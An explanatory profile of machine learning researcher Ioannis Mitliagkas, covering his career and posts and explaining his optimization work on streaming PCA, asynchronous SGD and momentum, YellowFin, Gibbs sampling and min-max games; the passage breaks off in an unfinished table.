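# Ioannis Mitliagkas: Career and Research in Machine Learning

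## Who is Ioannis Mitliagkas, and what posts has he held?

Ioannis Mitliagkas (Γιάννης Μητλιάγκας) is a machine learning researcher in Montréal. He is an associate professor of computer science at Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a publicly funded research award, and works part-time at Google DeepMind. Much of his research concerns optimization, the mathematics of finding good settings for a model and of how much time, memory and communication the search takes.

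A handful of terms recur in any account of this work. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The *loss* is the number that training tries to make small, and it measures how wrong the model is on its data. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is training by repeated small steps that lower the loss, each computed from a random sample of the data, since going through all the data at every step would take too long. *Momentum* means adding a fraction of the previous step to the current one, which speeds up or steadies training. One line covers both methods:

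w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t) + β·[w(t) − w(t−1)]

Here w(t) stands for the parameters after t steps, and g(t) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current sample rises fastest. The step size is η, and β is the fraction of the previous step that carries over. Setting β to zero gives plain SGD.

In a *min-max game*, one set of parameters lowers an objective while another raises it. The usual example is a pair of networks in which one produces fake images and the other classifies images as real or fake.

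The goal of training is *generalization*, which is how well a trained model performs on data not used in its training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on, as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs has to label blurred ones.

### From Crete to Stanford

Mitliagkas started out as an electrical engineer in telecommunications. He wrote his master's thesis, *Joint power and admission control for Ad-hoc and cognitive underlay networks* (2010), at the Technical University of Crete under Nikolaos Sidiropoulos. His current institutions' biographies begin with his PhD, and it is unclear where he took his first degree.

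The journal version of the Crete work came out in December 2011, after conference papers in 2008 and 2010. Its third author was Ananthram Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory, and a US Army research contract paid for part of the work. *Joint power and admission control for Ad-Hoc and cognitive underlay networks* (Mitliagkas, Sidiropoulos and Swami, 2011) addresses a problem that arises when many radios share a frequency. Each transmitter's signal is interference at everyone else's receiver, so a radio that raises its power to get through makes reception worse for its neighbours. Power control means finding a set of transmission powers that gives every connection the quality it needs. Sometimes no such set exists, and the network has to turn some users away, which is called admission control.

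The two decisions depend on each other, because the right powers depend on who stays. Together they form an NP-hard problem, meaning that the worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Mitliagkas and colleagues reformulated the problem so that they could replace it with a convex approximation, which has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. In numerical tests, this approach did better than earlier methods and in certain cases came close to the optimum. They then distributed the computation across the radios, which alternate between solving the approximation and agreeing on a user to drop. Both phases need only local communication, and the result matches that of the centralized version.

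On his website Mitliagkas files these papers under "Older publications" and calls the experience "my gateway into information theory, optimization and statistics".

By the time the journal paper appeared, he had moved to the University of Texas at Austin for a PhD in electrical and computer engineering. He probably moved in 2010 or shortly before, since his publication list includes a 2010 conference paper with Sriram Vishwanath, who supervised his PhD with Constantine Caramanis. The university's record for his dissertation, *Resource-constrained, scalable learning*, lists both supervisors and the date August 2015, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Ioannis Mitliagkas*, gives the same advisers and year. The dissertation is about learning from data when memory, storage or network capacity is limited. Vishwanath co-wrote the first two Austin papers on Mitliagkas's list, from 2010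 and 2011. Caramanis co-wrote all of them from 2011 on, so the day-to-day collaboration seems to have shifted towards him.

Mitliagkas then held a postdoctoral position in the departments of statistics and computer science at Stanford. He worked with the statistician Lester Mackey and the computer scientist Christopher Ré on random sampling methods and on training spread over many machines. His news list includes an invitation to speak at NVIDIA in July 2016 and a talk at Google that August. He visited Microsoft Research in New England and in Cambridge over the following winter.

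### Montréal

In September 2017, Mitliagkas joined Université de Montréal as an assistant professor and began work at Mila. The university promoted him to associate professor with tenure on 1 June 2022. He is in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research, known by its French initials, DIRO.

Several web pages still list Mitliagkas as an assistant professor, the rank he held before his promotion. The English version of CIFAR's *Ioannis Mitliagkas* has "assistant professor", and the French version has "professeur adjoint", the Québec title for the same rank. The French version of Mila's *Ioannis Mitliagkas* gives the old rank, "professeur adjoint", in the heading and the current one, "professeur associé", in the biography.

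Each autumn, Mitliagkas teaches the machine learning course to between 100 and 200 graduate students (180 in 2018). In winter he teaches an advanced class on the theory of deep learning, which he started in January 2018 under the title *Theoretical principles for deep learning*. He has also taught optimization for several summers in the deep learning course at Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school.

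Mitliagkas co-founded MTL MLOpt, a seminar that meets every two weeks, and hosted its first two seasons. It brings together optimization researchers from Mila, Université de Montréal, McGill University, and the Google, Samsung, Meta and Microsoft laboratories. He also co-organized an early series of workshops on min-max games. He pursued that interest at Berkeley from January to March 2022, during a semester on learning and games at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science.

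Mitliagkas is also an affiliated researcher at Archimedes, a research unit in Athens, Greece, for artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms. He spent sabbaticals there in the winter semesters of 2024 and 2025. The European Union's NextGenerationEU programme funds the unit through the Greek recovery plan, according to the funding notice on Archimedes' page *Ioannis Mitliagkas*.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

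CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a research organization funded by governments, foundations, companies and individual donors. In 2017 the federal government chose it to lead the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a C$125 million plan to keep Canada prominent in AI. Canada had trained many of the researchers behind deep learning and risked losing them to employers elsewhere. The strategy therefore included the chairs programme, which CIFAR (2018) said was meant to attract and retain more than 50 leading researchers.

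The holder of a chair remains a university professor and belongs to one of three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. The institutes nominate the chairs. Each chair comes with five years of dedicated funding for research and for training students, as Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reports that the chairs help institutes and universities pay for faculty and their labs.

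Mitliagkas was in the first cohort, which CIFAR announced in Montréal on 3 December 2018. Its 29 members shared C$30 million. An international committee reviewed the nominees, with members from universities such as Stanford and Princeton and companies including Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook. Fourteen of the 29 belonged to Mila. Mila's announcement misspells his name as "Ioannis Mitliagkis" and lists him with Yoshua Bengio, then the institute's scientific director, and Simon Lacoste-Julien, who became one of his most frequent co-authors. CIFAR described the cohort as a mixture of established experts and promising early-career researchers, and Mitliagkas was clearly in the second group, fifteen months into his first faculty post.

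CIFAR renewed Mitliagkas's chair in 2023, according to the appointment dates on his CIFAR profile, *Ioannis Mitliagkas*. CIFAR made the programme's first five-year renewals that year, after a panel reviewed each holder's accomplishments and leadership. The seven renewals that Sandusky (2023) reported in *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* were all at the Vector Institute, so the profile is the only evidence of Mitliagkas's renewal. If his renewal was also for five years, it runs until 2028.

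The award is less exclusive than it was in 2018 because the programme has grown almost fivefold. In *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, Davidson (2026) counts 143 chairs after a round of 42 appointments and renewals in May 2026.

### Google, and who pays for the research

In September 2022, three months after getting tenure, Mitliagkas started working part-time at Google Brain in Montréal as a staff research scientist, a senior grade. He wrote at the time that he was looking forward to "deepening my connection to larger scale problems in industry". Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and the post is now at Google DeepMind. Mila's page *Ioannis Mitliagkas* still listed it in November 2026, along with his professorship and chair.

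Adriana Romero-Soriano, one of the new chairs in Sandusky's announcement, also has ties to a company, as Mitliagkas does. She is affiliated with McGill University and Meta's AI laboratory.

Companies also fund Mitliagkas's university group. On his website, he lists Samsung, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind, his part-time employer, as funders. Intel and NVIDIA donated access to hardware, and SigOpt let the group use its model-tuning software. He gives no amounts or dates, so it is unclear how much of the group's budget comes from companies.

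The other funders on the list are mostly public. Besides CIFAR, they include NSERC, the federal research council for science and engineering, which awarded him a Discovery grant in April 2019, and FRQNT, its Québec counterpart. The list also includes Apogée, the French name of a federal fund for large university research programmes. IVADO, a Montréal consortium for AI research and training, also gave scholarships to two of his postdocs, Nicolas Loizou and Kartik Ahuja.

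### Students and postdocs

Mitliagkas says his most important responsibility is supervising about a dozen junior researchers. In his call for applicants for autumn 2025, he promised to give extra attention to people from unusual backgrounds, underrepresented groups, and regions under threat of war, occupation or political instability.

His first doctoral student to graduate, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, defended her thesis in January 2023, a little over five years after he arrived in Montréal. Two more followed in the spring of 2024. The table shows where the main people who have left the group went first, and their later moves where Mitliagkas records them. His news entries stop in June 2024, so some will have changed jobs since.

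| Name | Position in the group | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau | PhD, January 2023 | Samsung's AI lab in Montréal |
| Reyhane Askari Hemmat | PhD, April 2024 | Meta, Montréal |
| Adam Ibrahim | PhD, June 2024 | H, an AI company in Paris |
| Nicolas Loizou | Postdoc | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins University |
| Manuela Girotti | Postdoc | Saint Mary's University, then Emory University |
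| Kartik Ahuja | Postdoc, until September 2022 | Meta's FAIR laboratory, Paris |
| Kilian Fatras | Postdoc | Research scientist, DreamFold |
| Rémi Piché-Taillefer | Master's, summer 2021 | Microsoft Research, Montréal |

All three PhD graduates went into industry, while two of the four postdocs took faculty jobs. Samsung and Microsoft, which help fund the group, each hired one of its graduates. Some people stayed longer, such as Brady Neal, who finished a master's degree in 2019 and continued with Mitliagkas for a PhD. Several summer interns later entered doctoral programmes elsewhere, among them Baptiste Goujaud at École Polytechnique in Paris and Seb Arnold at the University of Southern California.

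### Public statements on AI risk

Mitliagkas's website and his profiles at Mila, CIFAR and Archimedes contain no statement on AI risk or AI governance, and an initial search found no public remarks on either topic elsewhere. The positions of his employer and colleagues are not evidence of his own.

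## What did he work on in Austin and at Stanford?

Mitliagkas's dissertation, *Resource-constrained, scalable learning*, uses principal component analysis to study limits on memory and storage, and PageRank to study limits on network traffic. When data arrive faster than anyone can store them, an algorithm has to process each item once and discard it.

### Principal components in one pass

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data with many measurements per item. If each item is a list of p numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, PCA finds the k directions in p-dimensional space along which the items vary most, so that k numbers can describe each item instead of p. The usual method first builds the covariance matrix, a p × p table of how each pair of measurements varies together. If p is a million, the table has a trillion entries, while ten directions take only ten million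 numbers to store.

In *Memory Limited, Streaming PCA* (2013), Mitliagkas, Caramanis and Jain gave an algorithm that never builds the table. For a single direction it works like this:

1. Pick a random direction q, a vector of length 1, and set a running total s to zero.
2. As each item x arrives, multiply x by its inner product with q, add the result to s, and discard x.
3. After a block of B items, rescale s to length 1. This is the new q.
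4. Reset s to zero and repeat with the next block.

To find k directions, the algorithm keeps k vectors and makes them perpendicular after every block. Its memory use is proportional to k·p, which is the least possible because the answer needs that much space.

Each block in effect multiplies q by an estimate of the covariance matrix. In the proof, every item has the form x = z·u + noise, where u is the hidden direction, z is a random number from the standard bell curve, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. Multiplying by the true covariance matrix multiplies the part of q along u by 1 + σ² and the rest by σ². If σ² is 1, each block therefore halves the rest relative to the part along u. A random starting direction has only about 1/√p of its length along u, so the number of blocks has to grow with log p.

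The blocks have to be large because the noise in a single item has a length of about √p, while the signal is only about 1. Averaging out the noise takes on the order of p items per block, and so about p·log p items in total. Methods that store the whole matrix need about p items, so saving memory requires about log p times as much data.

The guarantee holds with 99% probability, and only for independent data of this idealized form. Real text doesn't fit that form exactly, but on a set of 1,500 documents the algorithm did about as well as the full computation, allowing for the extra logarithm. It also extracted seven directions from 8.2 million PubMed documents in a few hours on a desktop computer, and these explained 7–10% of the variance. The best possible figure is unknown because the collection was too large for conventional PCA. The thesis later covers data in which most entries are missing.

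The proof was more novel than the low memory use. Oja's algorithm, published in 1982, uses just as little memory and adjusts q after every item instead of every block, but in 2013 nobody had shown how many items it needs. Researchers later did, and Oja's algorithm has become the usual reference point. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* (2026) calls it a standard method, and mentions that streaming PCA now helps to reduce the memory used in training large language models. *Streaming PCA* (2026) still gives avoiding the p × p table as the motivation. In simulations with three nearly tied leading directions, a hard case, *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates* (2026) found that Oja's algorithm gave results comparable to those of ordinary PCA. The 2013 theorem still holds, but Oja's algorithm seems to have displaced the block algorithm.

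### PageRank with fewer messages

PageRank scores the pages of a network by importance, giving a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. Equivalently, a page's PageRank is the share of time a surfer would spend there in the long run if they followed a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%. The standard computation repeatedly passes part of each page's score along each of its links, which causes heavy traffic when the pages are spread over many machines.

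Users often want only the top 10 to 1,000 pages. To find them, *FrogWild!* (Mitliagkas, Borokhovich and colleagues, 2015) replaces the flow of scores with a limited number of random walkers, or "frogs". Each frog starts on a random page. At every step it stops with probability 15% and otherwise follows a random link, and the algorithm counts where the frogs end up. The result matches the surfer's behaviour because the surfer's position depends only on the steps since the last jump. To save time, the algorithm also halts all remaining frogs after t steps.

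The other saving comes from synchronizing copies less often. GraphLab, the software they modified, keeps copies of a heavily linked page on several machines and normally updates every copy after each step. With few walkers, most of those updates are unnecessary. They changed about ten lines of code so that GraphLab updates each copy only with probability s, and only updated copies send walkers onward. The drawback is that two walkers on the same page may have to leave through the same copy, which correlates their paths, so together they provide less information than two independent walkers.

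The paper bounds the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the k pages chosen fall short of the best k, in total PageRank, by less than

√(0.85^(t+1) / 0.15) + √( (k/δ) · [1/N + (1 − s²)·m] )

where N is the number of walkers and m is the probability that two of them meet. The first term is the cost of stopping early, and the second is the cost of using few walkers and skipping updates. In large networks meetings are rare, so skipping updates costs little.

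The main test ran 800,000 walkers for four steps on a Twitter network with 41.6 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. On 12 rented machines, GraphLab's own program took about 7.5 seconds per iteration, while FrogWild took less than one second. According to the thesis, FrogWild was 7 to 10 times faster for certain approximation tasks. It used less than a tenth of the network traffic of one or two rounds of the standard method. With s at 0.7 or above, its list of top pages was always more accurate than the list from one standard round.

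The theorem does not explain this success, so the case for stopping at four steps is purely experimental. At four steps, the first term of the bound is about 1.7, while the PageRank of all pages adds up to 1, so the bound is uninformative until at least 11 steps. The speedup was measured against GraphLab 2.2, then the fastest system of its kind, and it is unclear how FrogWild would compare with current graph software.

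### Asynchrony as momentum

FrogWild is named after HogWild!, a way of running SGD on many processors without making them wait for each other. Ré, who worked with Mitliagkas at Stanford, was one of HogWild!'s inventors.

In asynchronous training, M workers share one set of parameters. Each worker reads the parameters, computes a gradient and applies its update whenever it finishes. By then other workers have usually changed the parameters, so the gradient is out of date. The delay is the number of updates made in between. In *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning*, Mitliagkas, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that under a simple model these delays have the same average effect as momentum. Many engineers had treated them as harmless noise or a nuisance.

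In the model, computation times are independent and exponentially distributed with the same average for all workers, and delays do not depend on which data a worker draws. Because exponential times are memoryless, a worker is no more likely than any other to finish next, however long it has been busy. So each of the M workers always has a 1/M chance of writing next, and the chance of a delay of exactly l updates is (1/M)·(1 − 1/M)^l.

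Write d(t) for the average step at time t, and G(t) for the average gradient at the parameters w(t). Averaging over the possible delays gives

d(t) = −(η/M) · [ G(t) + (1 − 1/M)·G(t−1) + (1 − 1/M)²·G(t−2) + … ]

The previous step, d(t−1), is the same sum shifted by one, starting from G(t−1). Everything after the first term in the brackets therefore adds up to (1 − 1/M)·d(t−1), which leaves

d(t) = (1 − 1/M)·d(t−1) − (η/M)·G(t)

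This is SGD with momentum 1 − 1/M and step size η/M. The derivation does not require a convex loss, so it applies to neural networks.

With 4 workers, the hidden momentum is 0.75. With 16 it is 0.94. Practitioners at the time commonly set momentum to 0.9 by hand whatever the number of workers. To a first approximation the two kinds add up, so an engineer who wants a total of 0.9 should set only about 0.15 with 4 workers. With 16 workers the hidden part is already too large, and the best setting may be zero or even negative. (The exact formula has a correction term, so plain subtraction is only a starting point.)

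In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR and ImageNet, the best hand-set momentum fell as the number of independently working groups of machines rose, as predicted. On CIFAR with 16 groups, tuning the momentum instead of leaving it at 0.9 cut the number of training steps by a factor of about 2.5, and allowing negative values cut it by another factor of two. Mitliagkas later returned to negative momentum in his work on min-max games. *Omnivore* (2016), the companion paper on the training system, reported direct measurements of the momentum that closely matched the theory.

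The weak point is the assumption that delays are exponentially distributed. Identical machines working on equal amounts of data tend to take similar times, so their delays would be far from exponential, and the formula would not follow if every delay were the same. Mitliagkas and colleagues called their own queueing model "simplistic" and relied on the measurements.

In *Taming Momentum in a Distributed Asynchronous Environment* (2019), Hakimi, Barkai and colleagues agreed that momentum makes outdated gradients more harmful, but they proposed a different solution. In their method, DANA, each worker computes its gradient at an estimate of where the parameters will be when the update arrives. This let them keep full momentum with 64 workers while losing almost no final accuracy. Most large training runs today are synchronous, with workers waiting for each other at every step, so the hidden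 momentum does not arise in them.

### YellowFin

If the right momentum depends on the hardware as well as the problem, it makes sense to have software choose it. In *YellowFin and the Art of Momentum Tuning*, Zhang and Mitliagkas (2017) built a tuner that updates the step size and momentum at every step of training. It was an alternative to Adam, a popular method that adapts a separate step size for each parameter. YellowFin uses a single step size and momentum value for the whole model.

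It relies on a property of momentum on a bowl-shaped loss. Let h be the curvature, or how sharply the bowl bends. Whenever

(1 − √β)² ≤ η·h ≤ (1 + √β)²

the distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of about √β per step, whatever the exact values of η and h. More momentum widens this range, so one step size can serve both flat and steep directions. To cover curvatures from h_min to h_max, the momentum must be at least

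β ≥ [ (√(h_max/h_min) − 1) / (√(h_max/h_min) + 1) ]²

For instance, if the steepest direction is 1,000 times as curved as the flattest, β must be at least 0.88. Subject to this limit, YellowFin picks the β that minimizes β·D² + η²·C, where η = (1 − √β)²/h_min, D is the estimated distance to the minimum, and C is the variance of the gradients. The first term favours fast progress and the second penalizes noise.

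YellowFin estimates all these quantities from the gradients that training already computes. For example, it uses the squared length of the gradient as a stand-in for curvature and tracks its largest and smallest values over the last 20 steps. The estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate, and the reasoning about bowls is only a guide for neural networks.

Zhang and Mitliagkas tested it on ResNets, which are image classifiers, and LSTMs, an older type of network for text. The table gives its speedup over Adam with a hand-tuned step size, measured by the number of steps needed to reach the same training loss. A value below 1 means it was slower than Adam.

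| Task | Momentum SGD, step size tuned by hand | YellowFin, no hand-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1.87 | 1.38 |
| Predicting words (Penn Treebank) | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Predicting characters (Shakespeare) | 2.49 | 3.28 |
| Parsing sentences (Wall Street Journal) | 1.33 | 2.33 |

Much of the gain over Adam thus came from momentum SGD itself, which beat Adam on four of the five tasks with momentum fixed at 0.9. YellowFin mainly added convenience, since it did about as well without a search for the step size.

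A "closed-loop" version of YellowFin uses the result on asynchrony. It estimates the total momentum from the movement of the parameters, compares it with the target, and lowers the explicit momentum when the total is too high. With 16 asynchronous workers on CIFAR-100, it needed about a twentieth of the steps of plain YellowFin and was 2.69 times as fast as Adam. The comparison with Adam probably overstates YellowFin's advantage, because Adam kept the step size that had worked best in synchronous training. The 2016 paper had argued that such comparisons require retuning for each level of asynchrony.

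Adam and its variants are still far more common than YellowFin, and these tests used models that are tiny by current standards.

### The order of updates in Gibbs sampling

The remaining Stanford work concerns Gibbs sampling, a way of drawing random examples from a probability distribution over many interdependent variables. The sampler fixes all variables but one, redraws that one from its distribution given the others, then moves to another. After enough updates, the values together are close to a sample from the full distribution. The number of updates this takes is called the mixing time.

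A scan is the order in which Gibbs sampling updates its variables. A random scan picks a variable at random each time, while a systematic scan goes through them in a fixed order. Systematic scans run faster on hardware because they read memory in sequence, but most of the theory covered random scans. Mathematicians had conjectured that the choice makes little difference, with a systematic scan at most a constant factor slower than a random one and at most a logarithmic factor faster. Roberts and Rosenthal had already refuted the first part of the conjecture. *Scan Order in Gibbs Sampling* (2016), which Mitliagkas wrote with He, De Sa and Ré, refuted the second.

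One of their counterexamples is a chain of n true-or-false variables. Each is almost certain to be true, but only if the one before it is true. If all of them start out false, a sweep from first to last sets them all to true in n updates. A random scan takes about n updates to reach each variable in turn, or n² in total. A sweep from last to first is about as slow because it sets only one variable to true per pass. For 100 variables, the first-to-last sweep takes 100 updates, while the other two take roughly 10,000.

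He and colleagues also proved a weaker version of the conjecture, showing that under mild conditions, changing the scan changes the mixing time by at most a polynomial factor. For technical reasons, the proof covers a "lazy" systematic scan, which skips updates at random. Later work confirmed and sharpened this result. *Solidarity of Gibbs Samplers* (2023) showed that if a random scan mixes rapidly, so does every fixed order. *Comparison Theorems for the Mixing Times of Systematic and Random Scan Dynamics* (2024) compared the scans by spectral gap, a measure of how fast the sampler approaches its target. It showed that if a random scan has gap γ, a full sweep has a gap of at least about γ/n, and that no better general bound is possible.

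*Improving Gibbs Sampler Scan Quality with DoGS* (Mitliagkas and Mackey, 2017) gives a method for improving a scan, the order in which a Gibbs sampler updates its variables. The method, DoGS, uses a table of influences, whose entry C(i,j) limits how much a change in variable j can shift the distribution of variable i. Each variable i has an error bound b(i), which starts at 1. Updating variable i replaces b(i) with the sum of C(i,j)·b(j) over the other variables. The user specifies which variables matter, and DoGS works backwards through an existing scan, replacing each update with the one that most reduces the final bound for those variables. The new scan never has a worse bound than the old one.

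The savings are largest when only a few variables matter, since distant ones barely affect them. In a grid of one million variables with a single variable of interest, 16 well-chosen updates had a guarantee at least as good as that of two million updates in the usual order. Planning them took 15 seconds. In a more realistic test, labelling the central part of photographs, DoGS used a sequence 5.5 times shorter than the standard one and had slightly lower error. Sampling took 0.37 seconds instead of 1.2 seconds.

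DoGS was designed for problems in which the total influence is below 1, meaning that the variables depend only weakly on each other. He and colleagues had pointed out that many models of interest don't meet a similar condition. Unlike a plain sweep, DoGS also needs a table of influences, and it is unclear whether it was used much outside the paper.

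## What has his Montréal group found about how training behaves?

Soon after moving to Montréal, Mitliagkas began studying min-max games. They had become a pressing problem because of generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, which train a generator to produce fake images and a discriminator to detect them. Training methods that work well when all parameters are adjusted to lower the same loss often fail when two networks have opposing objectives.

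### Why games rotate

The simplest example is the game f(x, y) = x·y, in which one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. The gradient for x is y, and the gradient for y is x. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − η·y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η·x(t)

Squaring both lines and adding them gives

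x(t+1)² + y(t+1)² = (1 + η²)·[x(t)² + y(t)²]

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step, so after 100 steps the players are about 1.6 times as far away as when they started. With a smaller η, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

The motion rotates because the joint step, (−y, x), is always at right angles to the line from the solution to the players' position. Each straight step ends slightly farther from the solution, so the players spiral outwards. With a single loss, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes from place to place is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and plain gradient steps near a minimum don't rotate. In the game x·y the eigenvalues are ±i, which correspond to pure rotation. Most games fall between these two cases.

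### Negative momentum

In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, including Mitliagkas and Lacoste-Julien, found a two-part remedy. The paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2019.

The first part is for the players to take turns, so that the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one. In the game x·y, this keeps x² + y² − η·x·y constant. For any step size η below 2, the players therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the solution, without converging to it or diverging.

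The second part is to make momentum negative, which means subtracting a fraction of the previous step. The players move along a curved path, and repeating the previous step would carry them outside the curve, so subtracting part of it pulls them inwards. Negative settings had already appeared in Mitliagkas's work on asynchronous training, but there they only cancelled excess momentum caused by delays. In games, the best total momentum can itself be negative.

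The theorem covers bilinear games, in which a matrix A multiplies the two players' parameters together. Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest positive singular values of A, which measure how strongly the players interact in different directions. If the players take turns with a step size of at most 1/σ_max, and the first has momentum −1/2 and the second has none, then the squared distance shrinks in the long run by a factor per step of

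max{ 1/2, 1 − η²·σ_min²/4 }

For x·y with η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9975. Solving the equation in the proof directly gives 0.9978, so the published constant slightly overstates how fast the method converges, but it still converges. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 620 steps. With η = 1, the largest step the theorem allows, it takes about five.

Negative momentum is not enough to make the game converge if the players move simultaneously. Gidel and colleagues proved that the game then diverges for any momentum of −1/16 or more, and they found no lower value that made it converge in numerical calculations.

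The theory is much weaker for games that are not bilinear. It shows that a little negative momentum can speed up convergence near a solution if the rotation is strong enough. If the players mostly have separate goals and their losses are much steeper in some directions than in others, positive momentum is better, as in ordinary training.

The experiments used GANs trained on small images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with the generator's momentum fixed at 0.5. Negative momentum in the discriminator generally gave better images. However, these GANs used the original "saturating" loss, which is notoriously hard to train. Most practitioners had already replaced it, so the results are only weak evidence about GANs as people actually trained them. Still, published GANs had moved toward lower momentum over the years, and some of the most successful used none.

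### How fast any method can be

Two papers from 2020 on Mitliagkas's publication list concern the speed of methods for games. One, by Azizian, Mitliagkas, Lacoste-Julien and Gidel, gives a tight analysis of extragradient's speed over the whole range of games, including those between pure rotation and ordinary minimization. Extragradient is an older method in which the players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In the game x·y, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% a step, about as fast as simultaneous steps make it grow, but each extragradient step requires computing two gradients.

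Ibrahim, Azizian, Gidel and Mitliagkas proved lower bounds, which are limits on convergence speed that no method of a given type can beat. The bounds are linear, meaning that on the hardest games in a class, the error shrinks by at best a fixed factor per step. A better algorithm can improve the factor, but only up to a limit set by the game's conditioning, which is roughly how unevenly the game responds in different directions.

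### Turning a game into a series of losses

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, but similar difficulties arise elsewhere, particularly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues proposed a way to handle such problems with the tools of ordinary training in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (2024). Mitliagkas and Gidel were the senior authors, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

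A variational inequality is a general problem that includes both minimization and min-max games. It asks for a point z* such that

F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z

In minimization, F is the gradient of the loss. In a game, F combines the first player's gradient with the second player's gradient, whose sign is reversed. Neural networks make F complicated as a function of their parameters, but it is often simple as a function of their outputs. The method uses this hidden simplicity:

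1. Compute the networks' current outputs, z.
2. Take a step in the space of outputs, to the target z − η·F(z).
3. Train the networks to produce the target, using the squared error as the loss. This is the surrogate loss, and any optimizer will do, including Adam.
4. Repeat with the new outputs.

Solving step 3 exactly every time is impractical, so it matters how much error the method can tolerate. Suppose training leaves a fraction α² of the surrogate loss that it could remove. When the original problem is to minimize a smooth loss, any α below 1 is good enough. For games, D'Orazio and colleagues proved convergence only when α is below μ/L and η is small enough, where μ measures how strongly F pulls towards the solution and L limits how fast F changes.

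Their counterexample is the game ½x² + x·y − ½y², which should be easy because the squared terms pull both players towards zero. An inexact solver that follows only the x·y term has α = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and spirals outwards for every step size. In this game μ/L is also 1/√2, so the theorem's condition cannot be relaxed here.

The theorem also requires the set of possible outputs to be convex. Linear models and networks large enough to fit any data meet this requirement, but many networks in between may not. There is also no general guarantee of how long step 3 takes.

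In a small test game based on matching pennies, taking ten training steps per target beat an earlier specialized method. Taking a hundred fitted each target more closely but reached the solution more slowly. In larger tests, the task was to predict how much reward a fixed policy would collect with two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The standard method, TD(0), corresponds to one step per target. Taking more steps gave lower final error with less data and computing time, and about 50 was a good compromise. A later paper on Mila's list, *Surrogate Loss Gradient Descent in Variational Inequalities with Linear Approximation*, works out how many steps make the best use of computing power for linear models.

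### Two conditions for ordinary training

Even when training minimizes a single loss, with no opponent, theory has trouble explaining why it works. A neural network's loss is not convex, so SGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, but in practice it rarely does. Mitliagkas's group looked for assumptions that real networks satisfy and that still guarantee progress.

Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality*, studied two such conditions. Let w* be the minimum nearest to the parameters w, and let g(w) be the gradient. The restricted secant inequality is

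g(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ·‖w − w*‖²

and the error bound is

‖g(w)‖ ≤ L·‖w − w*‖

The first guarantees that a downhill step makes progress towards the minimum. The second limits the length of the gradient, and therefore how far a step can go sideways. Some non-convex losses satisfy both, but a loss with flat regions away from its minima does not.

Under these conditions, a gradient step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². The best step size is η = μ/L², which gives a factor of 1 − μ²/L². If L is ten times μ, the squared distance shrinks by at least 1% a step.

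The main result is that no algorithm using only gradients and loss values has a better guarantee. The proof uses an adversary who supplies the gradients without having decided where the minimum is. Because the two conditions restrict each gradient separately, the adversary only has to ensure that some possible locations remain consistent with all the gradients so far. After the first gradient, these locations form a sphere in a high-dimensional space. Each further gradient reduces the sphere by one dimension and multiplies its radius by √(1 − μ²/L²). Wherever the algorithm moves next, some remaining location is at least one radius away, so the adversary can put the minimum there. The dimensions eventually run out, so the result holds only while there are fewer steps than parameters, which is hardly a restriction for a network with millions of parameters.

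Momentum therefore cannot improve the guarantee. Since momentum does help in training real networks, their losses must have some useful property that the two conditions don't capture.

To see whether the conditions apply in practice, the group trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every gradient during training satisfied both conditions with respect to the final parameters, even though each came from a random sample of the data. But L was about 2,200 times μ, so the theorem guarantees a reduction in squared distance of less than 0.5% over the whole run of about 18,000 steps. Leaving out the first 30 epochs (passes through the data) lowers the ratio to 220, but the guaranteed reduction over the rest of the run is still only about 29%, so the conditions are far too loose to explain why training succeeded.

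### No Wrong Turns

The follow-up, *No Wrong Turns* (2023, published at ICML in 2024), measured typical behaviour instead of the worst case. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues trained each network twice with the same random seed. The first run gave the final parameters. The second retraced the path and recorded, at every step, the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction towards the final parameters. A cosine of 1 means that the downhill direction points straight at the final parameters, 0 means that it is at right angles to them, and a negative value means that it points away.

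| Network and data | Cosine | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
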